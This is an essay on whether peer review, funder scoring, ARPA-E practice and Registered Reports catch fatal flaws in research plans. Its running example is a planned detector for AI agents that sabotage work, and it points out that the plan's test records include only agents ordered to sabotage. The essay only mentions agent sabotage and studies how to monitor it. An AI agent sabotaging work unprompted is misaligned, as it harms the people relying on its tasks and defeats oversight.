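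A reviewer who misses a planted error is sometimes right, because not every planted error is a real flaw. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in machine-learning experiment proposals and had people with graduate training check a sample. They estimated that about 86% were real flaws. In many of the other cases, the checkers thought the altered design was a legitimate alternative. Reviewers do no better on natural errors in medical papers than on planted ones, according to the few figures available. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials.

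A plan also lacks the results that a manuscript contains, and a strange result can alert a reviewer to a mistake in the method. The reviewer of a plan has to imagine the results, and often has to notice something that isn't there. The detector plan, for example, describes its test records accurately but includes none from agents that nobody ordered to sabotage anything. Omissions may be especially hard to spot, at least for AI systems. Of the 100 planted errors in Litvak (2026), *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, the seven that no system caught were all deletions. However, the reviewer of a plan can ask the authors about anything missing while there is still time to add it.

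The biggest gap in this evidence concerns false alarms. Baxt, Godlee and Schroter all used deliberately flawed papers, so a reviewer who objected to everything would have got a perfect score. Unusually, the 2009 study of code reading counted false alarms as well as defects. Readers with a checklist reported slightly more false alarms than readers without one, though the difference was not significant. To estimate how many sound plans a review would stop, researchers would have to mix untouched documents with altered ones and record how often reviewers reject each kind. They would also need experts to judge every objection that didn't match a planted error, since even an untouched plan can have a fatal flaw.

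## Whether funders' judgements before funding predict results

Experiments with planted errors provide little evidence of how many sound projects a review would stop. Funders' records contain thousands of real plans, the scores reviewers gave them before work began, and the results of the projects that went ahead, so they may be a better source. However, most rejected plans never went ahead, so the records lack results for them.

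### What the records leave out

In the earlier example, a £5,000 review flagged 19 of every 100 plans, and seven of those were sound. A funder using that review would fund the other 81 projects and see 18 fail, but wouldn't learn whether the 19 it stopped would have failed. Its records would look much the same if only 22% of its applicants had flawed plans and its reviewers had flagged plans at random. A funder therefore can't work out its hit rate or its false stops by counting failed projects.

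Most researchers settle for a narrower question, which is whether the funded projects with better scores did better than the funded projects with worse ones. This comparison makes reviewers look less skilled than they are, because nearly all the funded projects had good scores. Suppose that scores have a correlation of 0.5 with results among all applicants, so that they explain 25% of the variation in results. If the scores follow a bell curve and the funder pays for the top 10%, the correlation among funded projects is only about 0.23, and scores explain about 5% of the variation. The general formula is

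r = ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²)

where ρ is the correlation among all applicants, r is the correlation among the funded ones, and u is the spread of scores among the funded ones divided by the spread among all applicants. In this example u is about 0.41.

The usual measures of success are also a poor guide to fatal flaws. Researchers count papers, citations and patents because these are easy to count. The team with the flawed sabotage detector would probably publish a paper, and other researchers might well cite it because the detector scored 95%.

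### Scores and results in American health research

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, has the largest set of records. An NIH panel gives each application a percentile score, its rank among the applications the panel has reviewed, with 0 as the best. The NIH then funds applications mostly in order of score until the money runs out.

Li and Agha (2015) studied 137,215 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. They compared grants that the same panel had scored in the same year, and adjusted for each applicant's publications, earlier grants, experience and university. A score about ten percentile points worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 14% fewer patents and 7% fewer papers overall, but 22% fewer papers among the most-cited 0.1%. Because of the adjustments, these results suggest that reviewers learned something from the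 proposals that was not in the applicants' CVs. The National Academies' *ARPA-E's Internal Operations* (2017), a chapter of an official evaluation of the US energy research agency, cites the study as evidence that peer review has some value.

*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same data. It analysed only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, since the NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Within that group, scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations. For a random pair of one highly cited grant and one less cited grant, the scores would put them in the right order 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% had produced no citations.

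The two papers disagree less than they seem to. The average grant in Li and Agha's sample of 137,000 received 291 citations, so a 15% difference is about 44 citations. That difference is clear in such a large sample, but the standard deviation between grants was 574 citations, so it accounts for only about 0.6% of the variation between individual grants, which is close to what Fang and colleagues found. An average gain of 15% may justify the cost of the panels for an agency that spends billions, but a small funder choosing between two good applications can learn almost nothing from a difference of a few points.

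The narrow range of scores is probably only part of the reason the figure is as low as 1%. If scores follow a bell curve, the formula above implies that they would explain about 4% of the variation among all applicants. This is a rough guess, because it assumes that the pattern among funded grants extends to rejected ones, and a different assumption about how scores are spread could make the figure several times higher. Fang and his colleagues also give reasons why even the small correlation might overstate how well scores predict results. Newer grants tend to have better scores because competition has increased, and they also collect more citations because scientists now cite more papers. Applications that the NIH funds despite a poor score often get a reduced budget, which could hold back their results.

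Neither paper tests whether panels catch fatal flaws. Fang and his colleagues write that people generally agree that peer review can separate sound applications from seriously flawed ones, but their data begin after that separation. For most of the period, NIH panels rejected 40% to 50% of applications without discussing them. Any skill at finding fatal flaws would show in these rejections, but there are no results to check them against. Among the funded grants, Li and Agha found no sign that a better score meant fewer papers in the least-cited fifth, so the scores seem to be better at predicting which projects will do very well than which will disappoint. But a project that fails completely may publish nothing, in which case it would not add to that count.

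Fang and his colleagues suggest that reviewers only identify the top 20% of applications, and that the NIH then choose among these by lottery or according to its priorities. New Zealand's Health Research Council already used a lottery for one type of grant. A lottery would save reviewers' time, but it would not reveal false stops unless it included some rejected plans. A funder could estimate its false-stop rate by paying for a small random sample of the plans its reviewers had rejected, though few boards would want to justify this to their donors.

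### How far reviewers agree

If two reviewers give the same plan very different scores, at least one score is a poor guide to the result. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier et al., 2018) describes a re-creation of the NIH process in which 43 reviewers assessed 25 applications. Neither their scores nor their written comments showed any agreement about quality. Reviewers also differed in how many weaknesses it took to lower a score. The outcome of a review seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on what it proposed. However, the NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications, some after resubmission, so reviewers who disagreed about which of these was best might still agree about which plans are bad.

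Some evidence suggests that funders' judgements before funding do predict results. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81% to 82% of the poorer applications but only 33% to 35% of the best ones. Greater expertise made no difference. This is encouraging for a review meant to find reasons to say no, but part of the contrast comes from the scale. Scores from 1.0 to 1.9 counted as fundable and scores from 2.0 to 5.0 as unfundable, so two reviewers could easily both score an application as unfundable for unrelated reasons. Their scores were further apart for the poorer applications than for the better ones.

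*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study and covers a full range of applications. It analysed 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. It measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between applications rather than from the reviewers or the circumstances. The funders' average reliability was between 0.50 and 0.65, below the 0.75 that researchers commonly call good. Single reviewers are much less reliable, and Hesselberg and colleagues cite earlier figures of 0.17 to 0.37 for individual reviewers at the US National Science Foundation. They calculate that, at the levels found in such studies, a funder would need 6 to 15 reviewers per application to reach 0.75.

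Only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement came from stable differences between reviewers, so a funder could do little to reduce it by adjusting the scores of harsh or generous reviewers. Most of the variation depended on the particular application or was unexplained. Reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed slightly more than ordinary panel members, and those assigned to review an application in depth disagreed slightly less. The Norwegian team concludes that clearer criteria and more structured forms are more likely to help than trying to change the reviewers, but expects only small improvements from them.

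Low reliability limits how well scores can predict results. If a panel's reliability is 0.5, its scores can explain at most 50% of the variation in results, even if the reviewers look for exactly the right things. That limit is far above the 1% explained in the NIH data, so disagreement among reviewers is probably not the main reason scores predict so little. Much of the unexplained variation may be due to luck, or to events that nobody could have foreseen from a proposal.

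High agreement between reviewers doesn't prove good judgement either. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found that expert reviewers of a large European fellowship and training programme agreed closely, even before they met to discuss each proposal. Their agreement could also reflect shared blind spots. Averaging the scores hides a lone objection, which may be the most valuable part of an adversarial review.

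### The penalty on novelty

Boudreau and colleagues (2016) ran an experiment on real proposals at an American medical school, randomly assigning 15 to each of 142 reviewers. They measured novelty by whether a proposal combined subjects that earlier papers had not combined. Reviewers gave "systematically" lower scores to highly novel proposals (quoted by the National Academies). Reviewers also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field.

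Both results complicate recruiting a murder board. Specialists may be harsher on familiar work because they can see its flaws, which is why a funder would invite them. Lower scores for novel work could also be correct, if unusual ideas fail more often. The experiment measured scores but not project outcomes, so it cannot show whether the low scores reflected good judgement or prejudice. Boudreau and his colleagues thought the pattern was more consistent with limits in how people think about new ideas than with random error or self-interest.

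If the penalty is partly prejudice, unusual plans are the most likely to be wrongly stopped, including some that could have been great successes. Li and Agha's results don't rule this out. They found that better scores went with more of the most-cited papers, but they studied only funded grants, so their data excluded any outstanding unusual plan that a panel had rejected.

The penalty for novelty may also depend on what the funder asks for. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) reports on reviews at ARPA-E, an energy agency that invites risky ideas. Reviewers who called a proposal "novel" gave it about the same score as those who did not, and reviewers who used "innovative", "risky" or "ambitious" gave higher scores than average. A reviewer's choice of adjective is a much cruder measure than Boudreau's, but these results suggest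 that reviewers can tolerate novelty when the funder asks for it.

### Funding projects that reviewers scored poorly

ARPA-E and DARPA, the defence agency it copies, both in effect ask applicants to answer the Heilmeier questions. Unlike DARPA, ARPA-E uses outside peer review, but it leaves the choice of projects to programme directors, technical experts on three-year terms. About three outside reviewers score and comment on each full proposal, and the applicants can reply to the criticisms. The programme director reads everything and recommends whether to fund the project, and the head of the agency nearly always accepts the recommendation. ARPA-E collects scores but isn't bound by them, so it funds many projects that another agency would have rejected, and researchers can see how those projects did.

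Goldstein and Kearney examined 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, of which ARPA-E selected 31%. For each programme, they worked out which projects would have won if ARPA-E had funded the proposals with the highest average scores. Of 165 completed projects, 55% would not have been funded on that basis. The figure would have been closer to 69% if the directors had ignored the scores, so the scores had some influence. An extra point on the five-point scale raised a proposal's chance of selection by about 19 percentage points.

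Directors liked proposals that at least one reviewer had rated highly, even if another had rated them poorly. Between two proposals with the same average score, they tended to prefer the one reviewers disagreed about more. They were also more likely to fund a proposal that a reviewer had called "creative", even after Goldstein and Kearney adjusted for its score. This is closer to the earlier model in which any reviewer can fund a plan than to the one in which any reviewer can stop it.

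The table compares completed projects that would have missed the cut with those that would have made it. The cut can be based on a proposal's average score, its harshest reviewer's score or its most generous reviewer's score. Differences are in percentage points and are adjusted for programme, grant size and type of organisation.

| Result by the end of 2015 | Share of all projects | Low average score | Low score from harshest reviewer | Low score from most generous reviewer |
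|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one paper | 45% | −6 | −2 | +7 |
| At least one patent application | 42% | +3 | −14 | −5 |
| Some commercial progress, such as private investment | 32% | +3 | +1 | +7 |
| Any of these | 75% | +4 | −11 | +5 |
| All of these | 8% | −2 | −4 | +5 |

Projects with low average scores did about as well as the others, but the estimates are imprecise. For papers, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 20 points worse to 9 points better. The outcomes are also early, and a few very large successes or a string of expensive failures might take decades to appear.

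Only two of the 15 differences were statistically significant, one of them marginally, and both involved the harshest reviewer. Projects that at least one reviewer had judged harshly were less likely to lead to a patent application or to produce any output. With 15 comparisons, one or two could easily look significant by chance. But we would also expect this pattern if the harshest reviewer had sometimes noticed a real flaw that the others missed. Other funders could check their own records for the same pattern without much effort.

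Reviewers' scores may still be useful, because the directors did not pick low-scoring proposals at random. They had read the comments and the replies, and presumably chose the proposals whose critics they thought were wrong. Similarly, about 1% of funded grants in the NIH data had scores worse than 50, and these did better than their scores would suggest. In both agencies, a knowledgeable person who could overrule the panel seems to have funded some good projects that would otherwise have been rejected. Nobody knows how the high-scoring proposals that ARPA-E turned down would have done, so the study cannot show that the directors chose better than the reviewers would have.

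In a more recent evaluation, companies that won an ARPA-E award went on to gain more patents and more follow-on funding than rejected applicants (Lowry, 2026, *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation*). Grist reports that the agency's $4 billion has led to more than $20 billion in additional funding and over 1,400 patents. These results are weak evidence that ARPA-E picks projects well, because a company with a $2 million grant should produce more patents than one without, even if the agency had chosen recipients at random.

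No study appears to isolate the effect of the Heilmeier questions. Every ARPA-E applicant answers them, so there is no comparison group. ARPA-E also uses independent directors, outside reviews and quarterly checks, any of which could explain any success it has. An agency could test the questions by asking a random half of its applicants to answer them and the rest to write an ordinary summary, then comparing how often reviewers found flaws in each group's applications.

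### How often ARPA-E changes or ends a project

The last Heilmeier question asks for mid-term and final "exams", and ARPA-E does something similar every three months. Its directors rate each project green if it is on track, yellow if it has missed a milestone but can recover, and red if it has missed a major milestone and may not recover. The National Academies found that 39% of projects were rated red in at least one quarter.

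Most projects that turned red carried on, even if the higher estimate of the termination rate is right. The evaluation counts 25 early terminations among 440 projects, or about 6%. It describes all 440 as completed, but elsewhere reports that only 234 had finished by the end of 2015, so the share may be nearer 11%. Nearly all the terminated projects were red at the end.

This leniency has a reasonable defence. About a third of red projects had improved to yellow or green by the next quarter, and some that stayed red for several quarters later recovered and finished. Automatically ending any project after two red quarters would have stopped them, sometimes only because a lead researcher was ill. But directors can also change a project's milestones, and at least 45% of projects had one added or removed. The records do not show how many recoveries came from better work and how many from easier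 milestones.

ARPA-E adjusts projects far more often than it ends them. *Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) reports that the agency often changed budgets and schedules, and did so more in response to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that it had cut back were less likely to produce early results than projects that ended up about the same size without a cut. Staff may therefore have been cutting the right projects, but a budget cut could also ruin a decent project. On average, though, the changes added $0.2 million and half a year to a project.

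About 70% of projects got a new director partway through, and these were no more likely to end early than the rest. The data therefore do not support the idea that a director who championed a risky proposal will protect it and that a successor will be readier to end it.

A funder that checks projects often and can drop a failing one after a year can take a chance on a plan that divides its reviewers. But the checks only help with flaws that cause missed milestones, so they would miss the flaw in the detector team's plan, because the team would be on track every quarter.

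### AstraZeneca's five questions

The nearest case of a fixed list of questions with results before and after comes from the drug industry. AstraZeneca, a British-Swedish drug company, reviewed its projects from 2005 to 2010, a period when its research was less productive than the industry average. In *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014), Cook and other company scientists describe the five-part framework that came out of the review. A project needs:

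- the right target, meaning a molecule in the body that really influences the disease
- the right tissue, meaning that enough of the drug reaches the place where it has to act
- the right safety, meaning a wide enough margin between a useful dose and a harmful one
- the right patient, meaning that the company can identify the people who will benefit
- the right commercial potential, meaning that the drug will be worth using and paying for when it arrives

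The items on the list roughly correspond to the kinds of fatal flaw a research plan can have. A wrong target is a flaw of concept, and a lack of commercial potential is a flaw of relevance. Unlike the Heilmeier questions, these items are specific to one kind of project and require evidence, so they are harder to answer with a well-written paragraph. Cook and his colleagues added the "right culture" as a sixth factor because a list helps little if teams are rewarded for continuing weak projects.

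*Impact of a five-dimensional framework on R&D productivity at AstraZeneca* (2018), by Paul Morgan and other company scientists, reports how often the drugs that AstraZeneca chose as candidates for human testing succeeded all the way through the final large trials. The rate was 4% between 2005 and 2010 and 19% between 2012 and 2016.

That is a large improvement, but the framework is only one possible cause. AstraZeneca overhauled its whole research strategy in 2011, concentrating on fewer diseases, reorganising its laboratories and improving its methods for testing targets and predicting side effects. Some recovery was likely anyway, because the company started from an unusually bad period and drew up its list by studying that period's failures. A drug normally takes longer than five years to go from selection through its final trials, so the later figure presumably combines different drugs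 at different stages. A few chance successes could raise it substantially. The people who reported the improvement also worked for the company.

A higher success rate can also hide false stops. Suppose a company has 100 candidate drugs, of which four would succeed. It could raise its success rate from 4% to 19% by selection alone if it dropped 79 failures and kept all four good drugs among the remaining 21. It would also reach 19% if it dropped 83 failures and one good drug, leaving three successes out of 16, but it would then have lost a quarter of its good drugs. That loss may be acceptable when a drug costs hundreds of millions to test, but a funder of cheap, unusual research could lose more from a missed success than it saved on the failures.

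## Registered Reports and the review of studies before data collection

A Registered Report is a journal article whose question and methods are reviewed and accepted in principle before the authors collect the data. Reviewers see the full plan of the study, including the statistical tests, while the authors can still change it, whereas a grant reviewer usually sees only an outline of the methods. The modern format began in 2013, mainly in psychology and neuroscience. More than 300 journals had adopted it by late 2021, according to *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, an account of a project that repeated well-known cancer experiments.

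### The two stages

At stage 1, the authors submit their question, hypotheses, methods, planned analysis and any pilot data. Reviewers judge whether the question matters and whether the methods can answer it. If they are satisfied, usually after revisions, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results, as long as the authors keep to the plan. The authors then carry out the study, and at stage 2 reviewers check that they did what they said they would and that the conclusions follow from the results.

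Editors can't reject a paper at stage 2 because the results are dull or because a reviewer notices a problem with the method late. *Practical routes to preregistration*, a guide for neuropsychologists, calls rejection at this stage "practically unheard of". A fatal flaw missed in the first review will therefore normally be published, perhaps with a sentence about it in the discussion. Journals can reasonably accept this because the rule stops reviewers from inventing objections to results they dislike. A funder doesn't need the same rule and should keep the right to stop a project when someone finds a flaw late.

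Funders could more usefully copy a table that many authors now include in their plans. Each row gives a question, the test that will answer it, and what the authors will conclude from each possible result. The detector team would have to write "Can it catch sabotage that nobody ordered?" beside "2,000 records, half from agents ordered to sabotage", whereas the team's answers to the Heilmeier questions put these statements seven questions apart.

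### Reviewing without a result

Ordinary peer review takes place after a study is finished, so a reviewer who finds a serious flaw can only recommend rejection or ask the authors to acknowledge it. By then the researchers may have wasted months or years, as the textbook chapter *Pre-registration and Registered Reports* points out. Reviewers also know the result, and may judge the methods less strictly when the finding is exciting.

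Stage 1 review changes the incentives for both reviewers and authors. Reviewers judge the plan before there are any results to sway them, and their advice can still improve the study. Authors have a good reason to take that advice, because the promise of publication depends on the plan. They also risk less by testing their idea more strictly, because a negative result no longer prevents publication.

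An editor at the journal Nature Human Behaviour, writing in *Learning from Registered Reports*, compares stage 1 to a critical lab meeting in which colleagues look for pitfalls and suggest ways round them. The editor gives an example of a flaw that is easy to catch this early. Researchers often calculate their sample size with popular software that cannot handle some of the more complicated designs they use it for. A study planned that way could easily be too small to answer its question, and before data collection the remedy may be as simple as recruiting more people.

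This friendliness can make fatal flaws harder to catch, because reviewers who want to help may be slow to say that a study is not worth doing. Nobody has the specific job of arguing that it will fail. Some reviewers also find a plan harder to judge than a finished paper. *Pre-results Review at the Journal of Development Economics*, by Foster, Karlan and colleagues, describes the format's first year at that journal, when referees and editors missed having a full set of results tables. The editors call those tables a crutch, though odd results can also expose a mistake.

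### Fewer positive results

The best-known evidence for Registered Reports comes from Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), who found that the first hypothesis was supported in 44% of 71 Registered Reports in psychology, compared with 96% of 152 ordinary papers.

Selective publication alone could produce the large gap in positive results between Registered Reports and ordinary articles, so the gap does not measure how many flaws reviewers caught. Suppose researchers run 100 studies, of which 44 support the hypothesis, and reviewers never improve a design. If all 100 appear as Registered Reports, 44% of the published results are positive. If ordinary journals publish the 44 successes and only two of the 56 failures, the share is 44 out of 46, or 96%.

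Catching flaws could even make positive results more common. A study that is too small often misses a real effect, so a reviewer who persuades the authors to enlarge it makes a positive result more likely. By contrast, the detector study would probably support its hypothesis if its fatal flaw were left uncorrected.

The two groups of papers also differ in other ways. Authors may choose Registered Reports for risky ideas that they expect to fail. Scheel and her colleagues drew their ordinary papers at random from those containing the phrase "test the hypothesis", so the topics differed too. Other researchers matched each of 170 Registered Reports with two ordinary papers and still found lower rates of support for the hypotheses in Registered Reports, so better matching does not seem to remove the gap. But a plan alone may not be enough to reduce positive results. Among 193 psychology studies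 whose authors had posted a plan online without a journal's review or promise to publish, positive results were no less common than among 193 similar studies without a posted plan, though the studies with plans had larger samples.

Parapsychology, the study of claims such as telepathy, offers an unusual check on Registered Reports because most scientists think they know the right answer. One of its journals ran an early version of the format from 1976 to 1992. *Registered reports*, an analysis of 60 of the journal's papers, found that 8.4% of the statistical tests in the pre-reviewed papers were significant, compared with 28.4% in the others. If telepathy does not exist, about 5% of tests should be significant by chance, which is within the margin of error around the 8.4%. The pre-reviewed papers were probably closer to the truth. However, the journal's promise to publish might explain the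 difference even if no reviewer spotted a flaw.

### Ratings of quality

Soderberg, Errington and colleagues (2021) tested quality more directly in *Initial evidence of research quality of registered reports*. They removed some of the details that showed which papers were Registered Reports, then had 353 researchers rate 29 Registered Reports and 57 comparison papers. About half of the comparison papers had the same lead author as a Registered Report, and the rest were on similar topics in the same journals. Each rater judged one paper of each kind, in random order, and scored the question and methods before seeing any results.

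Raters scored Registered Reports higher on average on all 19 criteria, with a mean difference of 0.46 on a scale from −4 to +4. The advantage was largest for the rigour of the methods and analysis, and for novelty it was too small to distinguish from zero. The ratings therefore provide little evidence that careful planning produces dull research.

These ratings are better evidence than the share of positive results, because a rater who sees the methods first can't be reacting to the findings. But the study can't show whether reviewers improved the plans or journals picked good ones from careful authors. Comparing papers by the same lead author helps only partly, since researchers may save their best-planned work for Registered Reports. Researchers from the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that promotes the format, led the study. In its announcement, *Initial evidence that Registered Reports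 are associated with greater research rigor* (2021), the center acknowledged that the comparison was not randomised and called for a randomised trial.

Nosek's *NSF Science of Science Proposal* (2022) set out plans for a randomised trial, but no results seem to have appeared. The evidence was still limited in June 2026, when SIPS's *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports* (2026), a review presented at a conference on improving psychology, singled out the review process itself as needing more study.

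### What stage 1 changes, and how long it takes

Journals' own records give a rough idea of how submitted plans fare. In its first two years with the format, PLOS Biology received 48 plans and sent 23% to reviewers. Pariente (2022), in *Premiering pre-registration at PLOS Biology*, reports that 88% of the reviewed plans were accepted in principle, compared with about 50% of the ordinary papers the journal reviews. Every accepted plan first went through a major revision that changed the design or the analysis.

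So editors made most of the rejections, while reviewers mostly helped fix the plans. The 100% revision rate doesn't show how serious the flaws were, because it would be the same if every reviewer had only asked for a slightly larger sample. To learn how many fatal flaws reviewers caught, someone would have to compare the first and final versions of each plan and judge whether the original study would have failed.

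The economics journal was much stricter at first, accepting five of the first 30 plans it decided on. According to Foster and his colleagues, the common problems were samples too small to detect a meaningful effect, an unconvincing case for the question, and too little detail about the analysis. Only the first is clearly a flaw that could ruin a study. In 2025 the journal received 52 plans, many of them mislabelled or ineligible. It sent 23 to referees and accepted 15 at stage 1, according to Development Impact's *The State of Development Journals 2026* (2026).

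These rejections did not necessarily end the projects, because researchers can still run a rejected study and publish it elsewhere. The journals' figures are therefore of little use for estimating how often review wrongly stops a project. If a funder rejected the same plans, the projects would often end.

Stage 1 review also misses flaws that appear only in the laboratory. In the cancer project, reviewers at the journal eLife had approved every protocol in advance, but about two thirds still needed changes once the experiments began.

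The main drawback for authors is the wait. At the economics journal, a decision took 70 days on average, slightly less than for an ordinary paper, but the five accepted plans took 136 days including revisions. If the detector team had its $1.5 million grant and sat idle for 136 days, the delay would use up about $370,000. But the company's security office will take four months to release the records anyway, so the team could request them on the first day and revise its plan while it waited, as long as the request did not commit it to the flawed set of jobs.

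Reviewers spend comparatively little time on a plan. Peer Community in Registered Reports, which reviews plans independently of journals, surveys its users, and Cardiff University's *PCI RR (Peer Community In Registered Reports)* publishes the results. Of 20 reviewers, 18 had spent several hours on a plan and the other two had spent several days. Most plans had two or three reviewers and went through at least two rounds of review, and one went through eight. Four of 34 authors felt some pressure to make invalid or unnecessary changes. The true share may be higher because these authors' plans had been successful, and 17 of the 20 reviewers had worked for the service.

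### Joint schemes between funders and journals

A grant proposal and a stage 1 plan overlap heavily, so some funders and journals have tried to review them together. In the simplest version, researchers send one plan to both and go through one review instead of two. If the review is favorable, they receive the money and the promise of publication at the same time.

The early schemes paired one funder with one journal, such as the Children's Tumor Foundation with PLOS ONE and Cancer Research UK with Nicotine & Tobacco Research. Cancer Research UK later formed a partnership with 13 journals, open to applicants for two of its awards. Researchers can turn a funded application into a stage 1 plan, and Pariente expects the grant reviewers to have useful comments beyond those they made on the application.

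If detailed review comes after the award, a reviewer who finds a fatal flaw can still prompt a redesign, but the funder has already chosen the project and may find it awkward to withdraw. A funder could instead award a small sum for writing the full plan and release the rest once reviewers approve it. For the detector, even $50,000 for planning would put only about 3% of the grant at risk. Funders would also need to keep the journal's test of importance separate from their own. Nature Human Behaviour once rejected a plan because it would interest only a small group of specialists, but a funder might want to help exactly that group.

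### Fixed plans and exploratory research

Critics object that researchers often don't know what they are looking for until they find it, and that a fixed plan discourages them from following up unexpected results. Defenders usually reply that authors may add any analysis they label as unplanned, and almost all published Registered Reports include some. Authors can also change the plan partway through with the editor's agreement. The economics journal expects to be especially flexible, because a change of government or a flooded road can disrupt any field experiment.

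This addresses the complaint about rules better than the one about motivation. Authors who are guaranteed publication may not bother to explore further, and Foster and his colleagues share this worry. They had hoped the guarantee would encourage bolder projects, but the first plans they received seemed no riskier than ordinary submissions.

Very early research that has no hypothesis still fits the format badly. One solution is to split the work. In the first Registered Report at PLOS Biology, the researchers explored one sample of data to develop their hypotheses, then fixed them and tested them on a second sample. A funder could do the same by paying for a few months of open-ended work and requiring a reviewed plan only for the expensive part that follows.

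### Pre-registration in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers tried a similar format at workshops at the NeurIPS conference in 2020 and 2021. They submitted proposals without results, reviewers chose among them, and researchers whose proposals were accepted then ran the experiments and wrote up what they found. Participants were volunteers, so the workshops provide little evidence of how the field as a whole would respond, and no major machine-learning conference appears to have made the format a regular track since. The nearest recent development is a broader pilot, Lifecycle Journal, which the Center for Open Science launched in 2025. Its evaluators can assess research from the planning stage onwards, as described in the center's annual report, *Strengthening the Foundations for Trustworthy, Open Research*.

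Slow review is probably one obstacle to using Registered Reports in machine learning. Many machine-learning experiments take a day or a week, so a review of two to four months would take longer than running the experiment. The model under study might be out of date before the reviewers finished. During the Covid pandemic, some journals reviewed faster by recruiting reviewers in advance and aiming to finish the first round in seven days. It is also hard to prove that nobody has already run a cheap experiment in private.

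Review before data collection is a better fit when the data are expensive to collect. The detector team will spend much of its money producing 10,000 records, and can then train a new version of the detector in hours. Before ordering the records, it could ask reviewers to approve the test cases and the conclusion it would draw from a score of 95%, and leave everything else open. Asking them to approve the detector's design would gain it little, because the design will change every week.

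## Case histories of murder boards, engineering red teams and Heilmeier's questions

Murder boards and engineering red teams rarely produce data that researchers can pool, so most of the evidence about them comes from single cases. A well-documented case can show how reviewers caught or missed a particular flaw, but not how often such reviews catch flaws, because nobody knows how many similar reviews went unreported.

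Suppose 200 murder boards each examine a plan with a fatal flaw, and 50 of them find it. If someone writes up half of the successes but only a tenth of the failures, readers will see 25 successes and 15 failures. The hit rate will look like 62.5% when it is really 25%.

Successes are easier to report because the person who ran the review usually tells the story, and teams whose projects failed have little desire to tell theirs. Often nobody connects a disappointing result with a question a panel forgot to ask years earlier. People also remember selectively. In DARPA's *Dr. George Heilmeier* (2007), an interview with the agency's former director, the interviewer asks how many projects survived his questions. Heilmeier couldn't really remember, and thought it would be better to ask how many had changed. He also said he'd had so many good days at the agency that "I don't remember the stuff that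 wasn't so good".

Spacecraft are an exception, because published cases about them lean towards mistakes that reviewers missed. The government has to investigate a crash and usually publishes its findings, but when a red team catches the same mistake in time, engineers correct the drawing and the news doesn't cover it.

### What Heilmeier asked of AI laboratories

In early 1975, J. C. R. Licklider ran the computing office at DARPA, which its staff and grantees still often called by its earlier name, ARPA. The office paid for most American AI research. On Easter Sunday he began a long message to the leaders of the main laboratories, and he sent it three days later as "Easter Message". Licklider (1975) warned them that Heilmeier, DARPA's new director, wanted university AI research to move towards problems of real military use.

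ARPA had spent more than $50 million on basic AI research over more than a decade. When asked what the country had gained from it, most defence officials answered "I don't know" or even "nothing". Licklider's office could name results, including much of time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once, and programs that matched human experts in parts of chemistry, medicine and mathematics. But Heilmeier wanted to know who in the Department of Defense needed the research and was "willing to put up some money on it now".

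His list of useful tasks included getting computers to read Morse code through noise, pick out key words in speech and help with sonar. By the Tuesday after Easter, his instructions were more specific. He wanted most of the AI research that ARPA funded to test whether the field could meet real military needs, and he wanted other agencies, such as the National Science Foundation, to pay for more of the basic research. The AI budget would not fall for the time being, but it now had to cover applications too.

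Heilmeier remembered the dispute differently. He told DARPA that the laboratories had sent him no reports from which he could judge their progress, and that they expected money without proposals. He asked them to recognise which operator was tapping out a Morse message and to automate the reading of sonar traces, which a few skilled Navy staff did by eye. In return, ARPA kept funding basic research. He thought both efforts were reasonably successful.

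Heilmeier's demand for a military buyer in the Easter Message is a stricter version of "Who cares?" from his list of questions, since a project can matter a great deal before anyone is ready to buy the result. He does not put the list to the laboratories question by question.

The pressure had begun before he arrived. In Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface*, Licklider recalls that the previous director refused to treat a document as a proposal unless it had milestones, so a Stanford proposal full of good ideas had to be completely restructured. Congress had added to this pressure with the Mansfield Amendment of 1969. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of government support for computing, the amendment limited the Defense Department to basic research of direct use to the military.

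### How Stanford's proposal fared

In February 1975, Licklider gave John McCarthy, the founder of Stanford's AI laboratory, detailed criticism of the laboratory's proposal. In his first response, a letter dated 17 February that may have been a draft, McCarthy said he could add a plain introduction, list past achievements and make the goals more definite. But he warned that the reasons for preferring one approach to another, or Stanford to another research group, were often technical.

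Four days later, on 21 February 1975, McCarthy wrote a warmer letter. He said that all his group leaders now had a reasonably clear idea of what ARPA wanted, and that one of them said the comments had "restored his faith in the government". The new introduction would make sense to someone with no background in computing.

Licklider had also asked whether the proposal could drop every mention of chess. McCarthy replied by citing the Russian A. S. Kronrod, who had called chess the fruit fly of AI. McCarthy added that elephants are more useful than fruit flies, but nobody can keep a thousand elephants in a bottle to study their genetics. His group was using chess problems to study how people combine reasoning with looking at a board, and had no plans to build a chess player. Deleting those mentions would have made the proposal easier to defend without changing the research.

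*Formal Reasoning* (1975) fared worst of the proposal's parts. McCarthy's group had written FOL, a program that checked proofs step by step. People supplied the proofs, which included proofs of theorems about prime numbers and finite groups and a proof that a binary adder circuit worked correctly. The group argued that, in the long run, machine-checked proofs were the most promising practical way to reduce the time needed to get correct programs.

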